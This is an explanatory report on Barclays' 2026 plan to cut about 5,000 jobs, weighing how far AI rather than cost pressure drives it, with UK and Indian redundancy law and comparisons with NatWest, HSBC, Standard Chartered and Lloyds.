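Unite wants Barclays to retrain its staff, and Vim Maru, the head of Barclays UK, seemed to expect something similar in April. NotLtd's *Barclays reopens the high street door as digital-only rivals circle* reports that when an interviewer asked him whether AI would cost jobs, he said cash machines had not wiped out cashiers, because banks moved them into fraud prevention as scams multiplied. Ingham writes that Maru was talking to Business Matters, but NotLtd, a sister title of Business Matters, attributes the interview to The Times.

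Barclays knows the history well. It installed the world's first cash machine in 1967, at a branch in Enfield, north London.

### What happened to the cashiers

Economists often make the same comparison, mainly because of research by James Bessen of Boston University. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), Bessen described how American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines without reducing the total number of tellers (cashiers). Each branch did need fewer tellers, and the average urban branch went from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas, and tellers spent more time selling products and less time counting cash.

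The number of tellers per urban branch fell by 35% while the number of branches rose by 43%, so the total number of urban tellers fell by about 7%. The new branches made up for most of the lost work, but they had other causes too, including a 1994 law that made it easier for American banks to open branches in other states.

Mobile banking then reversed the trend. The US had around 600,000 tellers in the late 2000s and roughly 350,000 by 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Banking apps remove most of the reasons to visit a branch, whereas cash machines do only part of a teller's job. Bessen's finding is right for the period he studied, but it doesn't show that the jobs were safe from later technology.

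The comparison is even weaker for Britain, which did not have the growth in branches that protected American tellers' jobs. British banks were already closing branches in the 1990s, and Barclays closed about 170 on a single day in April 2000.

Barclays did redeploy cashiers, though. Retail Banker International reported on the bank's 2014 plan to turn more than 6,500 of them into "community bankers", who would walk around the branch with iPads and help customers use the machines. They moved up a job grade and received an average pay rise of 2.8%, or about £500 each. This is a good example of what Maru described, but it came only months after the bank announced the 1,700 job cuts that Unite called a "colossal mistake".

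Many of the cashiers' new jobs can't have lasted long. Barclays has shut around 80% of its branches since 2019, five years after the cashiers changed roles, and has 206 left, according to City AM's *Barclays reverses branch cuts as bank managers return to high street*. That implies it had about 1,000 branches in 2019.

Fraud prevention jobs weren't entirely safe either. Retail Banker International's *Barclays unveils fresh downsizing exercise with 460 roles at risk* quotes Unite as saying that the bank had cut 170 fraud operations staff in Coventry the year before.

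### Developers and back-office staff

Bessen's explanation applies to any job in which technology makes the work cheaper. Employment can hold up if customers or managers then want much more of that work. Software fits this fairly well because there is usually a backlog of projects. Cheaper code could keep developers employed, as cheaper branches did for tellers. But Barclays is already cutting developers, so demand for their work does not seem to be growing fast enough.

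Making back-office work cheaper does little to increase demand for it. Customers don't make more payments just because the bank can check its records more cheaply, or open a second account because the first was approved faster. Most of the saving is therefore likely to come from employing fewer people to do the work.

The skills also differ. A cashier who became a community banker stayed in the same building and served the same customers. Someone who reconciles payments may never have spoken to a customer, and would need more training to become a mortgage adviser. A developer could move more easily into testing AI systems or preparing data for them, although Barclays may need fewer people for this work than it is cutting.

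Maru had customer-facing work in mind instead. NotLtd reports that Barclays was using AI in back-office processes to give staff more time to talk to customers, and that it planned to open new branches and bring back the title of bank manager. Maru did not say how many branches. If Barclays opened 50 with ten staff each, it would create 500 jobs, a tenth of the number it is cutting, and none of them would help an employee in India.

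The speed of the change also matters. Cash machines spread over decades, so banks could reduce cashier numbers by not replacing people who retired. Barclays plans to cut 4,000 jobs in six months, which leaves less time for retirements to reduce staff numbers.

### What Barclays offers

Barclays has a written policy of trying to keep staff. It consults Unite on major changes "to minimise job losses and prioritise reskilling and redeployment", according to Barclays Bank PLC's *Form 20-F* (2026), an annual report for American regulators. The policy for its European business is slightly weaker because it aims to minimise "compulsory job losses" (Barclays Bank Ireland, 2026), which the bank could do by persuading people to leave voluntarily.

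Neither document guarantees anyone a job. Barclays does not appear to have published the notice, severance or retraining terms for the 2026 cuts, so its earlier deals are the best guide to them.

The most detailed example is from 2005, when Barclays was outsourcing some of its IT work. TechCentral.ie's *Barclays agreement paves way for others to follow* (2005) reports that the bank agreed with Unifi, the finance union of the time, to give staff three months' warning of changes that might affect their jobs. Barclays also offered voluntary redundancy, a £2 million redeployment fund or up to £2,000 a person for training in a new career, and three months' pay for anyone it could neither redeploy nor retrain. It had 9,000 IT staff in Britain, so the fund came to about £220 each, enough for serious retraining only if a small minority needed it.

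Later deals focused on the terms on which staff left. When Barclays cut 422 IT jobs, it opened a voluntary redundancy register to limit compulsory redundancies, according to ITPro's *Barclays slashes 422 IT jobs*. In the 2023 round of 900 British job cuts, Unite won better payments and support, including for people with less than two years' service, The Financial Gazette reported.

That last concession was worth having because those employees have no legal right to redundancy pay. Derbyshire County Council's *Redundancy frequently asked questions* gives the requirement of two years' service and part of the statutory formula, which is half a week's pay for each full year worked under the age of 22. Employees get one week's pay for each full year worked from 22 to 40, and one and a half weeks' pay for each year from 41. The law caps the weekly pay used in this calculation at £751. A 45-year-old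 with ten years' service would get 12 weeks' pay, or at most about £9,000. Large banks often pay more than this minimum.

### How often redeployment works

Barclays has not said how many of the people affected in 2026 it expects to redeploy, and its past results varied widely. In the exercise that put 460 roles at risk, the bank was expected, according to press reports, to redeploy about 400 people (87%) and cut just over 50 roles. The 400 figure is better evidence of how many jobs Barclays offered than of how many people took them, because the roles at risk were in the West Midlands and the jobs on offer were in Northampton, Manchester and Glasgow. Unite warned of "a large number of compulsory redundancies", presumably because many people would be unable to move.

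People Matters describes what seems to be a more recent case, in the bank's London marketing department. About 50 employees attended a meeting about the threat to their roles. Barclays later laid off some of the department's staff and redeployed others, and further departures were due to follow. The success rate of redeployment can't be calculated without the number in each group.

The number of vacancies the bank will have is more useful here than evidence from one department, which would be a poor guide to a programme of 5,000 cuts.

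If 8% of Barclays' 93,000 staff resigned or retired each year, about 3,700 would leave in six months, close to the 4,000 jobs the bank planned to cut in the second half of 2026. Barclays could not leave all those posts empty, because some of the leavers would be traders, branch staff or others whose work must continue. But it might be able to fill the posts it must keep with staff it would otherwise dismiss.

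Moving staff into existing vacancies saves Barclays money. If a payments clerk fills a vacancy in the fraud team, the bank avoids a redundancy payment and the cost of recruiting externally, and it still has one fewer job. Barclays could therefore meet Unite's demand for retraining and still cut all 5,000 jobs.

If Barclays instead created a new job for the same clerk, it would keep paying a salary it had planned to save. Cross expected savings to cover the restructuring charges in about a year, which would be impossible if most of the people affected stayed on the payroll in extra jobs. How many people Barclays can redeploy without giving up its savings target therefore depends on how many vacancies it must fill and how many of those affected could learn the work.

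The size of the restructuring charge suggests that Barclays expected many people to leave with severance, even if some of the money goes on other costs. A bank that cuts jobs through resignations and internal moves pays little severance.

### When the bank must consult

UK law gives staff a right to be consulted about redundancies, but no right to retraining. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, an employer must consult staff collectively if it proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days. An establishment is usually a single workplace, and voluntary redundancies normally count towards the total.

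| Redundancies proposed at one establishment | Minimum time between the start of talks and the first dismissal | Latest start for a dismissal on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | No collective minimum | None |
| 20 to 99 | 30 days | 1 December |
| 100 or more | 45 days | 16 November |

If Barclays began talks at a large site on 22 October, the first dismissals there could take effect on 6 December, so the year-end target was legally possible on the day of the announcement. If talks began after 16 November, no dismissals through this process could lawfully take effect at that site before January.

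Notice periods make the timetable tighter. An employer can't give notice of dismissal until it has finished consulting, and someone with 12 or more years' service is entitled to at least 12 weeks' notice. If Barclays gave that person notice on 6 December, the job would end on 28 February 2027. The bank can end the job sooner by paying for the notice period instead, if the contract allows it or the employee agrees. Otherwise, some people whose roles it counts as cut in 2026 will still be on the payroll in 2027.

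The employer must consult the union it recognises for the affected group, even if some employees in that group are not members. Barclays recognises Unite for much of its British workforce. Unite's 2026 pay deal gave a 5.35% rise to around 20,000 lower-paid staff alone. Employees outside the groups Unite represents can elect their own representatives.

The talks must cover ways to avoid dismissals, reduce their number and soften their effects, and the employer must aim for an agreement. Unite can therefore raise retraining in the talks. When Barclays earlier planned to cut 450 jobs, the union offered to work with the bank on retraining and redeployment, according to City AM's *Barclays*. But if the two sides fail to agree after proper talks, Barclays can go ahead with the cuts.

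A tribunal may find a dismissal unfair if the employer did not reasonably search for another job to offer the employee. An employee who accepts a different role can try it for four weeks without losing the right to redundancy pay, but one who unreasonably refuses a suitable offer can lose that pay.

### What changes under the Employment Rights Act

An employer that fails to consult properly may have to pay each affected employee a "protective award". The Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled the maximum from 90 to 180 days' pay in April 2026. For someone earning £40,000, the limit rose from about £9,900 to £19,700. If a tribunal made the full award to 500 people on that salary, Barclays would owe almost £10 million. Delaying their dismissals by a month would cost much less, about £1.7 million in salaries, so Barclays has a good reason to start the talks on time.

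The Act will also change which redundancies count towards the threshold for collective consultation. At present, an employer can close many small workplaces without consulting collectively if each loses fewer than 20 people. When the retailer Woolworths collapsed, staff at its smaller stores received no protective award for this reason, and the European Court of Justice accepted in 2015 that each store could be counted separately. Under the Act, the government plans to add a second test in 2027, based on redundancies across the whole organisation. This could matter to Barclays' branch staff, but it comes too late for dismissals in 2026.

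Another change, from 1 January 2027, cuts the length of service employees need to claim unfair dismissal from two years to six months. This gives Barclays a small legal incentive to finish dismissing newer staff by the end of December. There is no sign that this influenced its timetable, which also matches its financial year.

### Must Barclays disclose the role of AI?

A UK employer must give staff representatives its reasons for redundancies in writing, but no rule requires it to state specifically that AI is one of them. It must also tell them in writing the number and type of jobs at risk, how it will choose who leaves, and how it will calculate any severance above the legal minimum. The employer must also disclose how many agency workers it uses and what they do, which could help Unite check whether contractors are taking over the work.

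The employer must also notify the government on a form called HR1. Employers can give the introduction of new technology as a reason for the cuts, but that would cover both an AI assistant and an ordinary accounting system. The government doesn't publish individual companies' forms, so even if Barclays answers honestly, the public won't learn from the form how many of the 5,000 jobs it is cutting because of AI.

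Giving a false reason can be expensive, though. UK Coal told unions that it was closing Ellington colliery in Northumberland for safety reasons, when its real reasons were economic. In 2007 the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the maximum protective award against the company. If Barclays had told Unite that AI was replacing a team when the bank only wanted to save money, the union might have a similar case, but it would be hard to prove because Barclays has publicly given several reasons for the cuts, including lower costs.

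### Staff in India

These rules protect staff who work in Britain, so they generally don't cover the bank's employees in India. People Matters puts Barclays' Indian workforce at more than 30,000, about a third of the total. If India lost jobs at the same rate as the rest of the bank, it would account for about 1,600 of the 5,000 cuts.

India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, gives workers with at least a year's service one month's notice, or a month's pay instead, and compensation of 15 days' pay for each year worked. It also requires the employer to pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund, which passes the money to the worker. Someone with five years' service would receive about two and a half months' pay in compensation and half a month's pay towards retraining.

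The Code's strongest protection requires employers to get government permission before large layoffs, but it covers only factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers, not bank offices. The Code also does not count managers or better-paid supervisors as workers. Indian courts have long disagreed about whether similar definitions cover software engineers, so some of the developers Barclays dismisses in India may have to rely on their contracts.

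## How Barclays compares with other UK banks

Like Barclays, NatWest and HSBC reduced their staff in 2026. Standard Chartered plans to cut about 8,000 jobs by 2030, and Lloyds has a new savings plan that may lead to cuts. These banks are probably responding to the same pressure to lower costs if they are cutting similar shares of their staff however much they use AI, but AI is probably a bigger cause if its heaviest users are cutting the most.

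### NatWest

NatWest published its results on 30 October, eight days after Barclays. NatWest's headcount fell by about 1,000 full-time equivalents between July and September, according to NatWest Group's *Q3 2026 Results* (2026). It still had about 800 more staff than at the start of the year because it had bought the wealth manager Evelyn Partners, which added about 2,200. Excluding Evelyn, its workforce shrank by 1,400 over the nine months.

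NatWest reduced its staff by about 400 in the first six months of the year and by 1,000 in the next three, a total of 2.3% of its roughly 60,000 staff. The reduction was larger than the year before, when The Independent covered the third-quarter results under the headline *NatWest earnings soar after 600 roles cut across the business*.

Some of the 1,400 may not have lost their jobs. Norman reports that around a quarter of the cuts were tied to the sale of Mentor, a consultancy that advises businesses on employment law and health and safety. Staff who move to the new owner leave NatWest's headcount but keep working. It is unclear whether he meant a quarter of the 1,000 or of the 1,400, so the sale accounts for about 250 or about 350 jobs. NatWest attributed all 1,400 to "ongoing transformation".

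The AI tools that NatWest described with its results are unlikely to explain many of the other cuts. One helps customers understand their spending and was still on trial. Another sorts fraud queries from credit card customers. Share Talk's *NatWest cuts 1,000 jobs in three months as AI transformation accelerates* reports that the bank's AI assistant, Cora, had handled 52,000 credit card issues. If each issue would have taken an employee ten minutes, Cora saved about 8,700 hours, roughly a year's work for five people. NatWest also uses AI for other work, including administration, but has not published how many hours this saves.

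NatWest's chief executive, Paul Thwaite, has spoken openly about AI's effect on jobs but has not given numbers. In June he said AI would take over some existing roles, but not whether the workforce would shrink, according to PYMNTS's *NatWest CEO Says AI Will Take Over Some Existing Banking Roles* (2026). Patrick Sullivan, who runs the think tank Parliament Street, accused him of "scaremongering the workforce" and wanted bank chiefs to publish "a clear action plan" instead (MPA's *Bank executive's artificial intelligence remarks spark calls for a concrete workforce plan* (2026)). In October, Thwaite said NatWest was creating some jobs in AI and changing others, but he would not say whether more cuts were coming, according to BriefTea's *NatWest Cuts 1,000 More Jobs in AI Efficiency Drive*.

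### Standard Chartered's plan

Standard Chartered has its headquarters in London but does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. In May 2026 it announced that it would cut more than 15% of the jobs in its corporate functions by 2030. 凤凰网's *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026) puts this at about 8,000 jobs, while Human Resources Director gives "more than 7,000". Both figures are probably estimates based on the same percentage. If 8,000 is 15%, about 53,000 people work in these functions.

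Standard Chartered's back-office centres in Chennai, Bangalore, Kuala Lumpur and Warsaw will lose the most jobs. MPA reported that AI would replace all 8,000 roles, but the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that the bank's reasons were both AI and simpler processes (*渣打银行CEO温特斯谈AI冲击就业*, 2026). The second account is more plausible for a plan that lasts over four years, and it resembles what Barclays said about its own cuts.

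Standard Chartered's income had risen 9% in the first quarter to a record $5.9 billion, so it was not in financial trouble. But it had set a target of raising income per employee by about 20% by 2028, which gives it a reason to cut jobs regardless of what AI can do. If income grew by only 10%, the bank would have to cut its staff by about 8% to reach the target.

### The "human capital" dispute

Bill Winters, the chief executive, caused an outcry that month when he told investors in Hong Kong that the bank's use of AI would in some cases replace "lower value human capital" with financial and investment capital. Economists use "human capital" to mean people's skills and experience, so Winters may have been describing work that earns the bank little. MPA, like many of his critics, took him to mean the staff who faced redundancy.

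凤凰网, drawing on the trade site Banking Dive, reports that Halimah Yacob, a former president of Singapore, called Winters's remark disturbing in a Facebook post. It also reports that Jamie Dimon, the head of the American bank JPMorgan Chase, thought Winters had put it clumsily. Dimon was criticising the wording more than the plan, and he has himself said that AI will "reduce jobs down the road".

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which regulates banks there, asked Standard Chartered whether it was using AI as a cover for job cuts. Five months later, Graham accused Barclays of much the same thing. The regulator's question was harder for a bank to ignore than Graham's accusation.

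Winters apologised on LinkedIn, writing that he knew he had upset some colleagues. He posted a transcript of his original remarks to show their context, and stressed that the bank was helping staff whose jobs were affected by automation. He did not withdraw the plan, and in November Chinese news sites were still reporting the target of about 8,000 cuts.

In August, Standard Chartered reorganised the departments where many of its cuts are likely to fall. Tanuj Kapilashrami, the chief operating officer, was already responsible for strategy and talent. From 1 October she also took charge of payment processing, trade operations, reconciliation and the Global Business Services division, according to the bank's *Management Team Update*. Putting one executive in charge of both staff development and back-office operations could make it easier to retrain people, but also to cut their jobs.

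Winters was more careful in public that autumn. CNA's *Standard Chartered CEO calls for AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he described human judgment as key to jobs. On 3 November he spoke at a summit in Hong Kong hosted by the Monetary Authority, the regulator that had questioned his bank. He acknowledged people's fear but said retraining could ease it. He said Standard Chartered had about 100,000 staff, as many as when he joined 11 years earlier, and that automation had removed about 25,000 roles in that time, which the bank had replaced with others.

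These figures are reassuring about the number of jobs but not about the people who held them. A payments clerk in Chennai gains nothing if the bank replaces her job with one for a data engineer in Singapore. Winters also said the bank could attract new people if some employees left, so he evidently did not expect to retrain everyone.

His figures also make the 2026 plan look less like a break with the past. By his account, Standard Chartered automated 25,000 roles in 11 years, or about 2,300 a year, mostly before generative AI. Cutting 8,000 between May 2026 and the end of 2030 would be slower, at about 1,700 a year. But the bank replaced the earlier roles with new ones, and it may not do so this time.

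### HSBC

In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that HSBC was considering 20,000 job cuts, the largest number linked to any British bank. Human Resources Director, citing Reuters, notes that HSBC had made no final decisions. The cuts would affect just under a tenth of its workforce of roughly 210,000.

HSBC's actual reductions are much smaller. 星島頭條's *滙控香港年半大減逾千人手 英國減幅更達10%* (2026), an article on a Hong Kong news site, uses HSBC's disclosures to show that the bank's headcount fell by 5,143 in the 18 months to June 2026. It fell by 2,559 in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as in the whole of 2025. Headcount in Hong Kong fell by more than 1,000 over the 18 months, mostly in 2025.

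HSBC's British workforce fell by up to 10%. If that happened over the same 18 months, the annual rate was almost 7%, faster than the cut of about 5% that Barclays is making worldwide. HSBC attributed the reductions to further simplification of its structure.

HSBC's finance chief, Pam Kaur, gave a similar explanation for the bank's savings in October. The bank had found $1.9 billion of the $2 billion it wanted to save by the end of 2026, according to Now財經台's *【削減成本】滙控CFO郭珮瑛：即將完成20億美元削成本計劃*. Kaur, who did not mention AI, attributed the savings to a reorganisation that began in early 2025, fewer overlapping jobs, changes among senior managers, and simpler products and processes.

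HSBC expects to save money with AI. Norman (2026), in *HSBC targets $100m in savings with Google Cloud AI tie-up*, reports on a deal to use Google's technology across the bank. The savings target is a twentieth of the $2 billion programme. Georges Elhedery, the chief executive, has said that AI will "destroy certain jobs and will create new jobs", which leaves open whether the workforce will grow or shrink.

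HSBC's British wealth management business may be the exception. In October, Moneycontrol Hindi's *HSBC Layoffs* (2026) reported that the bank planned to cut about 70% of the financial advisers and about half of the management and specialist posts in that business. Those affected were expected to leave by the end of the month. Share Talk links the cuts to the introduction of AI-driven services.

If that is right, this is the most direct case among the five banks of AI replacing customer-facing staff. But a bank might also cut advisers because advising people with modest savings is expensive and earns little. HSBC is not leaving the business. According to a Now財經台 headline, Kaur called British wealth management a priority and said the bank was still hiring for it.

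### Lloyds

Lloyds has given no number for job cuts. In July its chief executive, Charlie Nunn, announced Accelerate 2030, a plan that includes around £2 billion of cost savings by that year. He said that AI was "going to impact work" and would "require us to reskill people and hire new people" (Norman, 2026, *‘It’s going to impact work’*). About half of the bank's AI work would improve or extend its services for customers, and the other half would help staff work more efficiently.

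Nunn said that Lloyds had already saved about £2 billion under its previous five-year strategy by changing its offices, improving its technology and making its operations more efficient. He expected to keep using "those kinds of levers". So, like Barclays, Lloyds has added AI to a savings plan about as large as its last one.

Figures from NatWest and Barclays give a rough idea of how many jobs Lloyds' new plan could remove. NatWest's workforce shrank by 1,400 while it saved about £420 million, or about 3,300 jobs for every £1 billion saved. Barclays is cutting 5,000 jobs and expects £1.1 billion of savings in 2027, or about 4,500 jobs for every £1 billion. At those rates, Lloyds would cut between 6,700 and 9,100 jobs by 2030. The true number could be far lower if more of Lloyds' savings come from offices and suppliers.

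IBTimes UK's *Lloyds Banking Group Builds 1,000 AI Jobs* (2026) reports that Lloyds will also create more than 1,000 AI-related jobs while it closes branches. These jobs would partly offset any cuts in its total headcount, but few branch staff are likely to have the skills for them.

### The banks on a common basis

The table gives each figure as an annual share of the bank's whole workforce. Standard Chartered's rate is calculated over the period from May 2026 to the end of 2030, using Winters' figure of 100,000 staff.

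| Bank | Reduction in jobs | Period | Status | Share of staff per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | About 5,000 | 2026 | Announced, partly done | 5.4% |
| NatWest, without Evelyn Partners | 1,400 | January to September 2026 | Done | 3.1% |
| NatWest, also without the Mentor sale | 1,050 to 1,150 | January to September 2026 | Done | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| HSBC | 5,143 | January 2025 to June 2026 | Done | 1.6% |
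| HSBC, latest half-year only | 2,559 | January to June 2026 | Done | 2.4% |
| HSBC, according to Bloomberg | About 20,000 | Not given | Reported, not decided | 3.2% over three years, or 1.9% over five |
| Standard Chartered | About 8,000 | May 2026 to end of 2030 | Announced | 1.7% |
| Lloyds | None given | By 2030 | Savings target only | Unknown |

Barclays is cutting jobs at the highest rate, more than three times Standard Chartered's, though some of the gap arises because the figures don't all measure the same thing.

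The biggest problem with this comparison is that the NatWest and HSBC figures are net of new hiring, whereas Barclays' 5,000 may be gross. For example, if NatWest created 600 jobs in the same nine months, it must have closed about 2,000, and its annual rate of job cuts would be 4.4% instead of 3.1%.

Takeovers and sales can change a bank's headcount without changing the amount of work. NatWest's total headcount grew in 2026 even though it was cutting jobs, and Barclays' year-end total could be equally misleading.

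Offshoring also affects the comparison, because if HSBC moves a job from Birmingham to Bangalore, its British headcount falls but its worldwide headcount does not. This may partly explain why its British workforce has shrunk so much faster than the group as a whole. Standard Chartered, like Barclays, is cutting jobs in its offshore centres, so moving work abroad is less likely to distort its figures.

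Standard Chartered's rate is also low partly because the table divides its cuts by all its staff, although the cuts fall only on corporate functions. Within those functions, it is cutting about 3.3% of jobs a year. If 60% of Barclays' cuts are in support functions, Barclays is cutting about 3,000 of roughly 70,000 support jobs, or 4.3%. On this measure, Barclays is cutting only about a third faster, though the two banks may define these functions differently. Standard Chartered's published headcount has been closer to 80,000 in recent years, so Winters's figure may include contractors. With 80,000 staff, the bank's overall rate would be 2.2%.

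### Does the comparison point to AI?

There is no common measure of how much each bank uses AI, so it isn't possible to test whether the heaviest users are cutting the most jobs. PYMNTS's *Lloyds Banking Group Mobilizes 800 AI Models to Slash Costs* (2026) puts the number of models at Lloyds at 800, and Barclays has mentioned more than 250 AI tools and models. If these counts measured AI use, Lloyds would be well ahead, yet Barclays has announced the 5,000 job cuts.

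But the number of models a bank runs is a poor guide to how AI affects its need for staff. A bank can use dozens of models to score loans or flag suspicious payments, as banks did long before generative AI, and still need as many people as the year before. A single good coding assistant could free more staff than all of those models combined. The banks also have no agreed definition of a single model.

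Cost pressure is easier to measure and fits the ranking better. Barclays expects a cost-to-income ratio in the high 50s for 2026. Norman reports that Lloyds expects 50%, and NatWest's was 45.7% for the first nine months. Barclays therefore has the highest ratio of the three, and it is cutting a larger share of its jobs than NatWest. Part of the gap comes from Barclays' large investment bank, since investment banking tends to cost more for each pound it earns. The evidence is weak because, without a job figure for Lloyds, it compares only two banks.

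NatWest also complicates the argument that a savings target explains the Barclays cuts. It saved £420 million, about 7% of its operating costs over the same nine months, which is slightly more than the 6% that Barclays hopes to save in 2027. But its workforce shrank at little more than half the rate. A bank can apparently save that much without cutting 5% of its jobs in a year, unless NatWest cut many more jobs than the net fall in its workforce.

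Barclays cut about 1,000 jobs in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of 2.2%, which was close to HSBC's 2.4%. Its cuts became unusual only in the second half, after it had increased its restructuring budget. This suggests that the extra money contributed more to the cuts than any improvement in its AI tools did.

NatWest's cuts sped up in the same months, though. Both banks may have cut faster because AI tools had become good enough to replace more staff, and banks tend to buy similar tools at similar times. But part of NatWest's third-quarter fall in headcount may be due to the Mentor sale. Deadlines could also explain some of the rush at HSBC and Barclays, because HSBC's savings programme and Barclays' 2024 plan both finish at the end of 2026.

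Comparisons with banks abroad don't settle the question either. 凤凰网 reports that DBS, Singapore's largest bank, announced plans in 2025 to cut its workforce by 10% over three years because of AI. That is about 3.3% a year, less than Barclays is cutting, even though Barclays attributes less of its cuts to AI. Citi is due to finish cutting 20,000 jobs by the end of 2026, but it announced the cuts in January 2024, when banks had barely begun to use generative AI.

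Banks' statements about AI cannot replace data. Standard Chartered's shares rose 2.5% in Hong Kong on the day it announced its cuts, but its chief executive, Bill Winters, had to apologise for how he described them. After that, any British bank chief had good reason to speak carefully about AI and jobs. Venkatakrishnan may have had Winters' experience in mind when he used the image of a cake.

The available figures don't show how much AI, rather than cost pressure, contributed to the job cuts, and figures for more banks might not help much. A bank that badly needs to lower its costs is also likely to push hardest to adopt AI, so the banks that use AI most could well cut the most jobs even if AI replaced hardly anyone. Comparing similar teams within one bank that have the same savings target, some with AI tools and some without, would be more useful. None of these banks has published such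 figures.

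## How reliable are employers' claims that AI caused job cuts?

When a company doesn't publish detailed figures, outsiders have to decide how far to trust its explanation for job cuts. Some critics suspect companies of "AI washing", which *Human Resources Director* describes as blaming AI for layoffs that have little to do with it. A company can also mislead by playing down AI's role.

Employers may exaggerate AI's role in job cuts to impress investors. Cuts after a disappointing quarter suggest that a business is struggling, but presenting them as part of an AI plan suggests that managers are modernising it. Saying that technology has changed the work can also make cuts look unavoidable, so executives don't have to defend the profit target that the cuts help to meet.

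An employer's main reason to play down AI's role in job cuts is to avoid conflict. Employees who expect AI to take their jobs may leave or refuse to help introduce it, and politicians may object. The political risk in Britain grew in the summer of 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister. The Star's *AI is starting to create jobs in the UK, Lloyds survey finds* (2026) reports that he took a tougher line on AI in his first weeks, warning about its effect on jobs and young people.

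Barclays' message fits both motives. Cross's remark about developers would appeal to investors, and Venkatakrishnan's about the icing might reassure staff. Barclays gave no number, which suited both motives because investors could imagine a large effect from AI and the union had no figure to attack.

Barclays did not attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, although few outsiders could have contradicted it. This suggests that it was not mainly trying to impress investors. But the outcry over Winters' remarks at Standard Chartered had made such a claim riskier, so the bank's motives are a poor guide to whether its account is accurate.

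### The Challenger counts

The best-known count of AI job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it adds up the cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. When Barclays made its announcement, *Human Resources Director* reported that US employers had cited AI for more than 120,000 cuts in 2026, over a fifth of the total. All announced cuts through September came to 573,195, down 39% from a year earlier.

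Job cuts rose again in November to 75,321, 71% more than in October, which brought the year's total to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. AI accounted for 20,992 of the November cuts and 142,393 of the year's, according to Challenger figures in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

The table breaks the year down, using the June edition of Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), summaries of the April and May editions by the exchange operator CME Group (2026), and totals to July from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Some rows show the difference between two running totals.

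| Period in 2026 | All announced US cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 217,362 | 27,645 | 13% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

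The share of announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI fell from 40% in May to 6% between August and October, then jumped to 28% in November. These swings probably reflect which large companies announced cuts, since AI tools did not get worse in late summer and then recover.

Procter & Gamble may account for much of November's total of job cuts attributed to AI, although it will spread its cuts over four years. The consumer goods company said that month that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and CFi.CN reports that it plans to do so through automation. Blumenfeld counts 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies in November, the industry's highest monthly total since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more cuts than any other state. CME Group warns that the report doesn't separate cuts planned for the near future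 from later ones.

Human Resources Director points out that the firm takes the reasons for job cuts from employers' announcements and doesn't independently check them. If companies exaggerate AI's role, the firm's count of cuts caused by AI will be too high.

The categories also overlap. The June report lists AI alongside economic conditions, closures, restructuring and lost contracts, but a company can cut jobs for several of these reasons at once. Barclays' 5,000 cuts would be hard to classify, since attributing them all to AI would contradict its chief executive and attributing them all to restructuring would ignore what Cross said about developers.

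Employers can truthfully cite AI as a reason for job cuts even when it hasn't taken over the work. Commenting on the April figures, Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that whether or not AI is replacing the jobs, "the money for those roles is", according to CME Group. The figures can therefore count an employer that dismisses people to pay for AI together with one whose AI has taken over its workers' tasks.

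The count can also be too low. It misses employers that cut jobs because of AI but give another reason, and those that shrink by not replacing people who leave. It also covers only cuts by employers in the United States, so it excludes most of Barclays' cuts.

### Fewer cuts, but more of them blamed on AI

The fall in total cuts is weaker evidence than it seems that AI isn't destroying many jobs, because federal cuts made the 2025 total unusually high. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 of that year's cuts to DOGE, the Trump administration's programme to shrink the federal government. Without those, the fall for January to November is about 21% instead of 41%.

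Over the same months, the number of cuts attributed to AI rose by 160%, or about 88,000. If AI caused all of the extra cuts, cuts from other causes must have fallen by much more. That is possible, but some employers that would have blamed "restructuring" in 2025 may now blame AI for the same kind of decision. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that she was not seeing AI replace workers in large numbers in the employment data.

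### What British employers say in confidence

Official surveys also rely on employers' accounts, but the statistics office cannot legally publish answers that identify a company. A firm therefore has little reason to tailor its answers to impress investors or reassure staff.

Britain's statistics office, the ONS, asked businesses about AI in June 2026. About 35% of those with ten or more employees used it, up from 12% in late 2023. Around half of businesses said AI had not changed their headcount, and just under 7% of medium-sized firms reported a reduction. Among businesses that used AI to improve their operations, 6% had reduced headcount and 1% had increased it.

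The survey leaves out finance and insurance, which seriously limits its use for understanding Barclays. The ONS explained this exclusion in *FOI reference* (2026), its reply to a request for figures on banks. The survey's percentages also count businesses rather than jobs, so a firm that cuts 5,000 jobs adds no more to the 7% than one that cuts five.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a larger international study, found even less effect. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia. About 2,000 belonged to the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, which recruits executives by phone from a random sample of firms. Around 90% of firms reported that AI had not affected employment over the previous three years. On average, firms expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.7% over the next three.

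At that rate, a company the size of Barclays would lose about 650 jobs to AI in three years. The average may understate large cuts, because Yotzov and colleagues counted every "large" effect as 7.5%, even if a firm meant 20%. The answers also date from November 2025 to January 2026, and AI tools have improved a good deal since.

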